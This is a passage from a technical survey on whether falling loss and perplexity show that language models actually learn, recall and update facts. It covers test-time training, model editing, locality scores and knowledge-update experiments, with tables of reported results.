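LongPPL needs a capable outside model to choose the key tokens, because it no longer separates good models from bad ones when each model chooses its own. An 8-billion-parameter model was good enough for this. LongPPL is also worse than ordinary perplexity at some other tasks. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared styles of short written-out reasoning in Gemma-3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. Like ordinary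 perplexity, LongPPL also mixes accuracy with confidence.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary perplexity tracks comprehension of long texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three studies in which it did not, but also cites work by Lu and others as support for it. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the available context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings. This can be true even if only a few tokens depend heavily on distant text, as long as most of the gains are small. Ordinary perplexity would then combine many small gains with a few large ones.

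### Learning how much each token should count

Distance is only one reason a token might matter. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) used benchmark scores to learn how much weight to give each token's loss. They measured many open models' losses on every token of 550 sample questions and answers, and attached a small scoring layer to a language model to assign the weights. Their program repeatedly fitted an S-shaped curve from weighted loss to benchmark score, then adjusted the weights to reduce the remaining errors. They trained it on results from smaller models and tested it on larger ones.

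The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared errors that they report.

| Benchmark | Learned weights | Equal weights | Loss on the correct answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

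Learned weights were much better on three of these benchmarks and slightly worse on HellaSwag. On all four, loss on the correct answer alone was the worst predictor. Perplexity on the answer worked well in the LongEval comparison, but that comparison followed one model at a time over different input lengths, while Ge and colleagues compared models from different developers. They think loss on the correct answer depends too much on what each developer put in the training data. A model that has seen many exam papers may give the right option a high probability because the format is familiar.

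In the reasoning examples, the learned weights were highest on tokens that required the model to combine information from earlier in the text, so it isn't enough to find the tokens where the answer appears. The program needed benchmark scores from dozens of models to learn these weights, so it can't find the decisive tokens for an ability that nobody has tested yet. Pachocki hopes loss will give an early warning in those cases.

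Even when researchers know which word should decide between two texts, a difference in perplexity may come from other words. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Each pair appeared in two prompts, one with the sentences labelled correctly and one with the labels swapped. A model passed if it gave the correctly labelled prompt a lower perplexity. The researchers then calculated, token by token, how much of the change in perplexity came from the decisive words.

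One study tested four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The decisive words contributed more than other words to the difference in perplexity, but they generally did not explain all of it. They explained the largest share on a task about ambiguous sentences, sometimes the whole difference, but at most half on tasks about pronouns and about whether a noun should refer to something living. Models could also pass most of the pairs in a task even when their perplexity did not change mainly at the decisive words.

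Some of this spread is harmless, because a changed word alters the context for everything after it. A model may reasonably assign a lower probability to the full stop after "himself" too. The study also tested grammar and stereotypes rather than facts supplied by a user. Still, its results are a reason to check individual tokens before concluding from a lower perplexity that a model has detected the right thing.

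### Training on the text while reading it

The difference between dense text and sparse facts matters most for test-time training, which updates a model while people are using it. The model reads a block of text, say 1,000 tokens, and predicts each token as it goes. The program then changes some of the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the mean loss on the block

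Here η sets the step size. After each update, the model reads the next block with the new weights. The loss is still a fair test of prediction because the model predicts each token before training on it.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a strong version called TTT-E2E in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. An ordinary Transformer uses full attention, which gives it access to every earlier token, so the computation needed for each new token grows with the length of the text. TTT-E2E has direct access to only the last 8,000 tokens. It has to store older information mainly in its weights, and it updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. During the original training, Tandon and colleagues also chose starting weights that would give a low loss after such updates, rather than before them.

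They trained models with three billion parameters and tested them on books. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and processed the longest inputs 2.7 times as fast. The updates helped, because the same kind of model without them did worst of the methods tested at 128,000 tokens. This is a success for someone who wants good continuations of a long book quickly.

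The researchers then hid a short code in a long text and asked for it back, a test known as "needle in a haystack".

| Length of text in tokens | Share of the text in the last 8,000 tokens | TTT-E2E | Same window, no updates | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
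| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 7% | 99% |

TTT-E2E found the code about as often as it would if it succeeded only when the code was in the last 8,000 tokens. The updates that lowered its loss don't seem to have improved its recall of the code. Results were similar on two harder versions of the test at 128,000 tokens, where TTT-E2E found 5% of the hidden numbers and 3% of the long random identifiers, compared with 86% and 64% for full attention.

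Tandon and colleagues explain that their method compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant, such as the code. Omitting them would barely change the average loss. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 760 million parameters and 8,000-token texts, TTT-E2E had a loss of 2.805 and a full-attention model had 2.827. That advantage of 0.022 nats per token would add up to about 2,800 nats over 128,000 tokens. Failing to remember a random seven-digit number adds only about 16 nats if the model spreads its probability evenly over all ten million possibilities.

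Most of TTT-E2E's advantage in loss came from earlier tokens, and it was already there before the first update, when the model had not yet learned anything from the text, so remembering the book can't explain all of it. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention has to use one set of weights for every possible later passage, while TTT-E2E can start with weights suited to the present block and change them later. If so, part of its lower loss reflects better starting weights.

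Other forms of test-time training do better at retrieval. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) added test-time updates to four open models, which kept their full attention. Their method, TTT-NTP, works inside selected layers because calculating the usual loss gradient through the whole model would be slow. At each position, it trains the layer towards the internal state that the model computes after reading the next token. The researchers trained the models further on long documents to prepare them for these updates, then tested them on RULER's 13 tasks with inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

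| Model | Original score | Change with TTT-NTP | Change with an earlier method, In-Place TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | +3.9 | −4.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6 | +3.0 | −8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | +4.1 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 |

Both methods were meant to help language models use long texts better, and both used the same data and amount of training. One helped and the other hurt, which shows that the result depends heavily on what the updates store. Even the helpful method lowered scores on the shortest inputs, by 1.7 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen3-4B. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about real documents, it raised accuracy by 5.6 points for Llama and 3.7 for Mistral. The test had only 215 questions, so these gains amount to about 12 and 8 more correct answers.

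These results are consistent with the weak retrieval of TTT-E2E. The models in the newer study still had full attention over the input, so the weight updates didn't have to store a code on their own. The program also restored the original weights after every question. The experiment shows that updates can help a model use a text that is still available, but it doesn't test whether the updated weights retain a fact once the text is gone.

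### Resetting the model between passages

Suppose a model trains on the first ten pages of a clinic's notes, and its loss on page eleven falls. It may have learned that these notes write "pt" for "patient", that they usually list symptoms before drugs, and that many of them concern asthma. All of this helps it predict page eleven, even if it doesn't know that one patient on page three is allergic to penicillin. Song and colleagues say that in dense text generally, a lower loss on the next part of a passage can come from its topic, style or nearby repetition, without the model having stored any fact in a form it could use to answer a question.

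Learning over a long stream makes the result even harder to interpret, because each update builds on all the earlier ones. By page eleven, the model has trained on ten pages, so the improvement doesn't show how much it learned from any one of them, let alone what it would learn from a single remark by a user.

Song and colleagues recommend comparing a stream condition with a reset condition. In the stream condition, the model keeps its updates from one passage to the next. In the reset condition, the program restores the original weights before each passage, trains the model on only the first part of that passage, and tests it on the rest. A third model, which is never updated, provides a baseline. Suppose the average results are as follows.

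| Condition | Loss on the second part of each passage, in nats |
|---|---|
| No updates | 2.50 |
| Updates, with a reset before each passage | 2.46 |
| Updates kept throughout the stream | 2.30 |

Training once on the current passage accounts for 0.04 of the 0.20 nats gained. The other 0.16 appear only when the model keeps what it learned from earlier passages. A developer with these results could fairly advertise that a tool adapts to a long project, but would have much weaker grounds for saying that it learns from one remark.

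People often want learning to accumulate. Tandon and colleagues point out that people don't reset their minds between tasks, and describe robotics research in which keeping the updates improved results much more than resetting them did. Resets are meant to identify where a gain came from, but a tool that works well only without them may still be useful.

A reset also can't separate a fact from the style and topic of its passage. Even after one passage, the model may predict the rest better only because it has learned that the notes are about asthma. One way to check is to train a second copy on the same passage with the allergy left out. If both copies improve equally on the following text, learning about the allergy did not cause the gain. Even if the first copy does better on the word "penicillin", someone still has to remove the notes and ask what the patient is allergic to. Song and colleagues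 did this kind of test with invented access codes.

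## Recalling a fact stated once

Suppose a user tells an assistant that the access code for an archive is "nexil-774". A program trains the model on that sentence and then removes the sentence from the input. Four later measurements could suggest that the model learned the code:

- The loss on the original sentence is lower than before.
- The answer likelihood is higher, so the model gives the code more probability when someone asks for it.
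- The model writes the code when asked.
- The model still writes the code when the question has different wording or comes after an unrelated conversation.

The user needs the last two. The first two take less compute to measure because they require only a teacher-forced run, but they can improve without any change in the model's answers.

### Lower loss and the same wrong answer

Song and colleagues tested this with invented codes, which no model could have seen in pretraining. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each code, they made one LoRA update with a single training step on the sentence that stated it. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and keeps the model's original weights fixed. The researchers then removed the sentence and asked for the code directly, with a reworded question, and after a delay, using 48 questions of each kind. The models answered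 by greedy decoding, with up to 24 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if its first line contained the code.

| Model | Fall in loss on the statement | Fall in loss on the answer, direct question | Fall in loss on the answer, reworded question | Correct answers of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.22 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0% |

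Both kinds of loss improved clearly in every model, but no model wrote a correct code. Two more runs of the smallest model with different random seeds also produced no correct codes. In the examples Song and colleagues print, the model answered "1234567890" whichever code they asked for. The smallest model answered all 48 direct questions when a search program put the right sentence back into its input, so the questions were not too hard.

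Smaller tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same outcome. Song and colleagues trained it on 24 user preferences or corrections and on 24 procedures. The loss on the direct answers fell by 0.71 and 0.85 respectively, but the model's behaviour never changed in the intended way. The failure on procedures is weaker evidence, because even with the instructions in the prompt the model followed only 4 to 14 of the 24 procedures, compared with 21 or 22 of the 24 preferences.

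### Why the extra probability did not help

A fall in loss of 0.50 to 0.67 nats multiplies a token's probability by about 1.7 to 2.0, so a right token that starts at 1% ends at 2% or slightly less. If a wrong token starts at 60%, greedy decoding still picks it. The right token would have to reach about 38% to overtake the wrong one, assuming its gain reduced the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. That would take a fall of 3.6 nats on that token, more than five times the largest average fall on direct answers in the experiment.

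This arithmetic assumes that the losses are averages per token. Song and colleagues do not say so outright, but one of their examples makes it almost certain. For "nexil-774", the loss on the answer fell from 5.29 to 4.70. If 5.29 were the total for the whole code, the model would have given the code a probability of 0.5% before seeing it. That is too high, because the chance of guessing three random digits is only 0.1%, a loss of 6.9 nats, and the model would also have had to predict "nexil".

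An average loss of 4.70 means that the typical token of the code had a probability of 0.9%, up from 0.5%. If the code is seven tokens long, the probability of the whole code rose about sixtyfold, but only to about one in 200 trillion. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities, instead of always picking the most likely one, would almost never produce the code either.

Some of the fall in loss may come only from the form of the codes. Every code in the printed examples consists of an invented word, a hyphen and three digits. If an update raises the hyphen's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss over seven tokens falls by 0.31 nats, although the model has learned only what codes look like. One could check for this by measuring how much the update lowers the loss on a different code of the same form. If that loss falls just as much, the model has learned the form and not the fact.

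Teacher forcing hides this problem because it supplies "nexil" before scoring the hyphen. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that one wrong token in a generated answer diverts everything after it. Once the model has written "1", "234567890" is a very natural continuation.

### A stronger update and its cost

An obvious remedy is to train harder on the sentence. Song and colleagues tried this with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They also asked it 144 unrelated questions, whose answers should have stayed the same.

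| Training steps | Direct recall | Reworded recall | Delayed recall | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 72.9% | 54.2% | 72.9% | 9.7% |

After 16 steps the model could usually give the code, but it now failed nine in ten of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly. The last column measures what researchers call locality, which means that an update makes the intended change and leaves other behaviour intact. An assistant that learns an archive's code and then fails most other questions is worse than one that never learned the code. Neither the loss on the statement nor the answer likelihood measures this damage, because both are computed only on text about the code.

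A setting between 4 and 16 steps may work better, but Song and colleagues did not test one at this size of LoRA update. They call the 16-step version a stress test, not a practical choice. Their result therefore doesn't prove that recall always reduces locality this much, but it shows why anyone who reports recall also needs to report locality.

Locality also means little without recall, because an update that changes nothing leaves every unrelated answer intact. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. After 1,000 edits to each model's facts, a method called GRACE had preserved all the unrelated answers tested, but the models gave the new answer to only about 2% of the questions whose answers it was supposed to change.

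Locality scores can also depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) scored an unedited Llama 3 model on a standard test set. On about half of the cases, the model got 35.7% under one rule and 97.6% under another, although a measure of unwanted change should give an unedited model a perfect score. Comparing each answer with the same model's answer before the update avoids this problem, because it does not penalise mistakes the model already made.

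### Was zero recall to be expected?

A critic could say the experiment was bound to fail. One small training step rarely teaches a model an arbitrary string, and greedy decoding hides any improvement that doesn't change the top-ranked token.

The first half of this objection is largely right. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) found much the same with a different kind of update. After one step on a made-up fact, a 4-billion-parameter model recalled 2% of the facts and a 27-billion-parameter model recalled 4%. Both recalled 76% when the fact was in the prompt. Neither experiment shows that weights can't store a fact.

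But the weakness of the update also makes the example useful. A developer who looked only at loss would have seen a clear improvement in all three models and might have reported that they could learn from a single remark. One case where loss improves and recall does not is enough to refute that inference. The experiment doesn't show how often loss misleads people about stronger methods, so the evidence on those methods matters more.

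Saka also trained on each fact 20 times. The 4-billion-parameter model recalled every fact in its original wording but only 50% when the question was reworded, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt. The larger model learned 100 facts written as plain questions and answers. It got 78% of reworded questions right in that plain layout, but only 30% in the chat format that assistants normally use. With the fact in the prompt, it got 80% in the chat format. Much of what it had learned was therefore tied to the layout of the training text.

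The stronger training also did harm. After the smaller model had learned 30 facts in a row, its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of that drop came from answers that left out the marker the scoring program looks for, but even under a more lenient scoring rule the score fell from 86% to 72%. The model's score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU hardly moved, so someone who checked only MMLU would have thought the updates were safe.

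Methods built for editing facts do better. They make targeted changes to a model, for example by finding and altering the weights that seem to store a fact. Developers had reported success rates of about 96%, but Yang and colleagues found an average of 38.5% when they used such methods to correct Llama 2's wrong answers to ordinary questions. Much of the difference arose because earlier tests used teacher forcing and cut each answer off at the length of the correct one.

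The second practice, cutting answers to the right length, hides mistakes that come after a correct start. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which counts as correct if the scorer reads only "April 1st". On Llama 3 8B, an editing method called ROME scored 78% with answers cut to the right length and 56% when answers ran until the model stopped generating. Both scores come from generated text with the same instructions, so teacher forcing can't explain the gap.

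Newer methods have closed part of the gap. *KLOD* (2026) reports tests of the answers that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters generated after 3,000 edits. Four of the versions tested reproduced at least 99.6% of the new facts when the question matched the training prompt, but only 48% to 62% when the question was reworded. The version that reached 62% kept most of its general capabilities, scoring 57.7 compared with 62.1 for a model that recalled none of the facts.

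Some methods therefore come close to solving recall in the original wording, and zero recall is not a general limit. Models still have difficulty recalling a fact when the wording changes, and a low loss on the training sentence does little to reveal this.

### Memorising a text without being able to answer questions

A model can memorise a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with models they trained from scratch, so they knew everything the models had read. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. After 540 passes through these biographies, one model predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time.

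They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model had memorised those people's biographies too, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions about them correctly. It got a third of the birth dates right and nearly all the other facts wrong. The birth date always came first in the biography, straight after the person's name.

That detail helps explain the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. Right after the person's name, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time, little better than chance. Just before the employer's name appeared, the same classifier was almost always right. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date, in this city, who studied this subject at this university,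 works for this company". A question that gives only the person's name leaves out most of those cues.

The loss on the biographies could not show this, because the cues are always present in a teacher-forced run. But when each person had five biographies with varied wording and sentence order, the classifiers could identify almost every fact as soon as the name appeared, and the share of correct answers rose to 96.6%. It rose to 41% with varied wording alone, and to 70% with the same sentences shuffled into five different orders.

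The same dependence on surrounding text appears when researchers add new documents to larger models. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that recall was worse for facts that came later in the training passage. Putting the original preceding text back in front of the question restored recall. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the loss can be misleading even before training, because a new fact may be a plausible continuation of the passage around it. A sentence about a bridge may make "1932" fairly likely as the year it opened, even though the model couldn't give the year if asked directly.

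Models sometimes memorise text that appears only a few times in their training data. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, wrote the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages tended to have low perplexity. In a model with 12 billion parameters, about 11% of the memorised passages had fewer than six copies in the training data and did not follow a simple repeating or counting pattern. But because the test supplies the start of the passage, it shows that a model can recite a text without showing that it can answer a question about it.

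When a fact appears only once, the model sees only one wording of it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls ordinary further pretraining on small collections ineffective, partly because a model may need thousands of examples of a fact. A common solution is to have another language model write paraphrases, but *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation and usually a powerful model. Its method instead replaces some of the input tokens at random during training and leaves the correct next tokens unchanged, so the model can't rely on seeing exactly the same words before the fact. This method improved on ordinary training across several datasets.

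Another approach is to change how much each token counts in training. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) trained models on facts about housing law. Legal citations made up 81% of the weight in the ordinary average loss, while the answers the models were supposed to learn made up 5%. When answers, citations and other prose were given equal weight, a Qwen model's score for telling apart cases with different correct answers rose from 0.65 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. The model still recognised the right citation about 98% of the time.

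Some of that gain came from bigger updates. When Heimann and Jacob lowered the learning rate so that both methods began with steps of about the same size, the gain shrank from 0.11 to 0.03. The score also compares probabilities, so it does not measure how often the model would write the right answer.

A model can also learn to recite a rule without learning to follow it. Saka trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the statement of a rule about sets of three whole numbers. The model could then recite the rule perfectly, but it was no better than chance at telling which sets obeyed it. Saka next put the rule in the prompt, recorded the model's judgments about example sets, and trained the model to make the same judgments without the rule. Across 100 such games, the trained model did almost as well without the rule as it had with the rule in the prompt (0.83 against 0.84 on the same kind of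 scale). In a related test, this sort of training changed the mathematics score by no more than 1.5 points, although it altered the weights more than the damaging fact training had, so the effect on the score depended more on what the model practised than on how much its weights changed.

### Learning one fact after another

An assistant in daily use would have to store many facts, and later learning is a bigger threat to them than delay, because each update changes weights that may hold earlier facts. Delay by itself does little harm, since the weights stay the same until the next update. This fits the 16-step test, where delayed recall was as high as direct recall.

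In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters twenty invented facts. They trained a LoRA update for each fact and merged it into the weights before training the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions asked for the fact itself, while others required the model to use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict scoring required the answer to reach the right conclusion. Lenient scoring also accepted an answer that only stated the fact.

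One study compared training on the same statement repeated in two formats with training on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Right after learning a fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring, so they could often state the fact without using it correctly. With varied examples, the difference was 3 or 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as long did not consistently help with the harder questions.

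Both models also forgot most answers about earlier facts, but the one trained on repeated statements forgot far more. After the twentieth fact, it answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. On a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

The researchers tested whether a model retains a fact longer if it learned the fact well initially. They taught a model one fact and then ten others, and varied the training data for each stage separately. The table gives the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

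| Training data for the first fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the first fact made no clear difference, but how it learned the later ones made a difference of almost 38 points. Testing recall straight after an update therefore can't show how long the fact will last, because that depends mostly on later training.

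The size of the updates may explain part of this. O'Neill and colleagues point out that repeating one sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Training on varied examples also did harm. After twenty facts, the model's average score on 100 general questions and tasks had fallen from 81% to 62%, and its accuracy in using a new fact supplied in the prompt had fallen from 83% to 74%.

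The researchers also followed the probability of a sentence stating each fact. They looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements had learned a fact and later failed every question about it. In the median case, the sentence kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. If the gain had been 10 nats, for example, 6.9 would remain, and the sentence would still be about a thousand times as probable as before training. Yet the model usually answered questions about the fact with content from a later one, which appeared in 225 of the 327 wrong answers.

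O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model may still store these facts but no longer be able to retrieve them. They acknowledge that they haven't shown this, since they measured only one sentence per fact and did not try to recover the answers from the model's internal state. Later training on similar sentences could also have made any sentence of this kind more probable. In either case, a developer who monitored only the loss on the stored sentences would think the model had kept most of what it had learned, even though it could no longer answer any of the test questions about those facts.

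## Replacing an old fact with a corrected one

A model has to do more to learn a correction than to learn a new fact, because it may already have an answer. Suppose a user's dentist moves her appointment from Tuesday to Friday. Once the assistant has learned this, it should answer "Friday" when she asks about the appointment or which day she has to leave work early. It should stop answering "Tuesday" to those questions, but still say that her piano lesson is on Tuesday. A recall test checks whether "Friday" appears in the answer, but it may not check whether the model has stopped answering "Tuesday".

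### Four possible outcomes

Song and colleagues sort the answers a model gives after a correction into four groups that don't overlap:

- Corrected only: the answer contains the new fact and not the old one.
- Old only: it contains the old fact and not the new one.
- Both: it contains the two together.
- Neither: it contains some other answer, or none.

Only the first counts as a success, but the loss on the correction can fall in all four. Suppose an update raises the probability of "Friday" from 0.05 to 0.20, which lowers the loss on that word by 1.39 nats. Each row of this table shows a model with that change. No other word has a probability above 0.10.

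| "Friday" | "Tuesday" | "Monday" | Answer under greedy decoding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | "Friday" | Corrected only |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | "Tuesday" | Old only |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | "Friday or Tuesday" | Both |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | "Monday" | Neither |

The model that gives both days assigns the same probabilities to the first word as the model that answers correctly. It goes wrong only after "Friday", and the loss on the reference answer doesn't cover anything after that word.

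Researchers can measure how often an updated model still gives the old answer. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports this rate for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters after single updates. With LoRA, the model gave the outdated answer to 9.8%, 6.8% and 3.6% of reworded questions on three test sets. The paper's own method reduced these figures to 1.3%, 2.2% and 0.03%.

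A low figure of this kind doesn't prove that the correction worked, because the model may have moved to a third answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a model that researchers had edited to answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris". After further fine-tuning on other material, it answered "London". The old answer may also still be in the model. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), common editing methods suppress the original facts without erasing them. Switching off a small set of weights, chosen using only a few edits, restored original facts that other edits had suppressed.

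### Correcting an access code

Song and colleagues tested corrections with the same three Qwen3 models and the same kind of invented access codes as in their recall experiment. Each of the 24 conflicts paired an old code for an archive with a later correction. They tested the one-step LoRA update and an external memory, which discarded the old sentence, kept the correction, and put it in the model's input when someone asked for the current code.

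| Method | Corrected only | Old only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| External memory with the old entry removed | 68 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The updated models also preserved 211 of 216 unrelated answers. The update would therefore have scored nearly full marks on a test that checked only that the old code was gone and other answers were unchanged, even though no model ever produced the correct code.

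However, the experiment is a limited test of replacing one fact with another. A one-step update had not made any code recallable, so there was probably no old answer for the correction to replace. Song and colleagues describe the result as a failure of recall, not just a failure to choose between two codes.

All four "both" answers came from the smallest model. One was "revok-247, not lixume-235", which would give a human reader the right code. The scoring instructions in *PACMI* (2026), a paper on outdated memories in AI agents, don't penalise an answer that mentions the old fact only as a contrast. Accepting such answers makes sense if a person will read them, but not if a program will copy them straight into a form. Researchers need to choose a rule before they see the answers, because here the choice could raise the smallest model's score from 20 out of 24 to as high as 24.

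### When the old entry stays in memory

The external memory did well partly because the program had already removed the old code. When Song and colleagues left both sentences in the store and searched for the current code by keyword, the search ranked the old sentence first in all 24 cases. The corrected sentence was always among the top three, but keyword matching doesn't show which of two similar sentences is newer.

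Even when a model receives the newest fact, it can still answer with an older one, as *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. For a small prototype described in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) had to add an explicit instruction that stored facts override the model's prior knowledge.

An assistant may also have stored conclusions that depend on the old fact, such as a note that the user can't attend a meeting on Tuesday. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested the effect of such conclusions with 462 questions asked after a correction. When the memory held both the corrected fact and an outdated conclusion, accuracy was 90.7%. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the conclusion's content rather than the extra text.

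Many corrections are implied rather than stated. A user who says she has sold her car implies that she no longer drives to work. *STALE* (2026) contains 400 such conflicts between an earlier belief and new information. It tests whether a model identifies the earlier belief as out of date, rejects a question based on the old situation, and takes the new one into account without being asked.

### News that contradicts what a model knows

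The access codes were new to the models, but most corrections concern something a model has already learned. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, built a test of such corrections called the Knowledge Update Playground (KUP). They had GPT-4o invent a plausible change for each of 1,000 subjects, including people, companies and events, and write five news articles about each change. In one example, a science festival in Edinburgh gives up all its private sponsors. They kept a change only if the models they were testing classified the old statement as true and the new one as false.

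They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for one pass over these articles, mixed with a much larger amount of real news about the same subjects. In a multiple-choice test, the models first generated text about the subject from memory, then chose between the new fact, the old fact and two other false statements. The table shows how well each model predicted the invented articles and which fact it chose.

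| Model and training | Perplexity on the articles | Chose the new fact | Chose the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 7.89 | 3.3% | 87.6% |
| Llama, ordinary training | 4.71 | 17.3% | 67.2% |
| Llama, with rewritten articles added | 4.66 | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama, with the model's own memories added | 4.32 | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Mistral, before training | 5.86 | 2.7% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, ordinary training | 3.00 | 4.2% | 88.3% |
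| Mistral, with rewritten articles added | 2.99 | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Mistral, with the model's own memories added | 2.85 | 34.5% | 57.8% |

The last method for each model is Li and Goyal's own. It puts a passage the model generated about a subject before each article on that subject, so that the new fact appears next to what the model had already learned.

Ordinary training lowered Llama's loss on the articles by about half a nat per token, yet the model still chose the old fact almost four times as often as the new one. The perplexities of the two middle Mistral versions differ by only 0.01, but one version chose the new fact nearly ten times as often as the other. Perplexity was somewhat useful for comparing methods, since the method with the lowest perplexity did best on Llama and second best on Mistral, but it did not reflect the largest difference in the Mistral results.

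Li and Goyal also looked within each model, comparing the articles behind the questions it answered correctly with those behind the questions it got wrong. After ordinary training, the perplexities were 4.60 for correct answers and 4.71 for wrong ones with Llama, and 2.93 and 2.99 with Mistral. They conclude there was no clear difference, although the articles behind correct answers had slightly lower perplexity in all twelve comparisons they report. The gap in loss was never more than 0.024 nats per token. The invented articles averaged about 660 tokens, so a large improvement on the few words that state the new fact would barely change the average. The perplexities alone could not have shown which facts a model had learned.

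Another comparison is weaker. Llama's perplexity was about 4.7 on the new articles and about 12 on statements of the old facts, yet the model still preferred the old facts. But the old facts were single sentences, while the new ones came in whole articles that the model had trained on. A model has little context for predicting the opening words of a text, and those words count for more when the text is short. A fair comparison would put the old and new facts in sentences of the same form.

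The models' answers reflected the new facts much less often when a question didn't mention the subject directly. Li and Goyal wrote 60 such questions about changes that both models had identified in the multiple-choice test. One asked which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, without naming the festival. Depending on the model and training method, 78% to 85% of the answers reflected the old fact and at most 3% reflected the new one. An answer could also avoid the mistake by leaving out the festival, but only 15% to 22% of answers reflected neither fact. With the right articles in the prompt, a quarter of the answers still reflected the old facts.

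*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked models during further pretraining and found that their accuracy on facts peaked and then fell while the loss kept improving. Developers often save copies of a model during training and keep the one with the lowest loss, but in these experiments that copy rarely had the most reliable knowledge.

### When the old answer should survive

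A model should sometimes keep the old fact. Someone who asks who sponsored the festival in 2022 needs the old answer, and Li and Goyal wanted their models to keep it. When they gave the trained models December 2023 as the current date, the models still classified at least 97% of the old statements as true. "Old only" is therefore a failure when the question is about the present, but it can be correct when the question is about the past.

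Some methods attach a date to each update. In *Engram Injection* (2026), the model produced the new answer in 96% to 100% of cases after dated updates. For dates before the change, it preferred the old answer 99% of the time.

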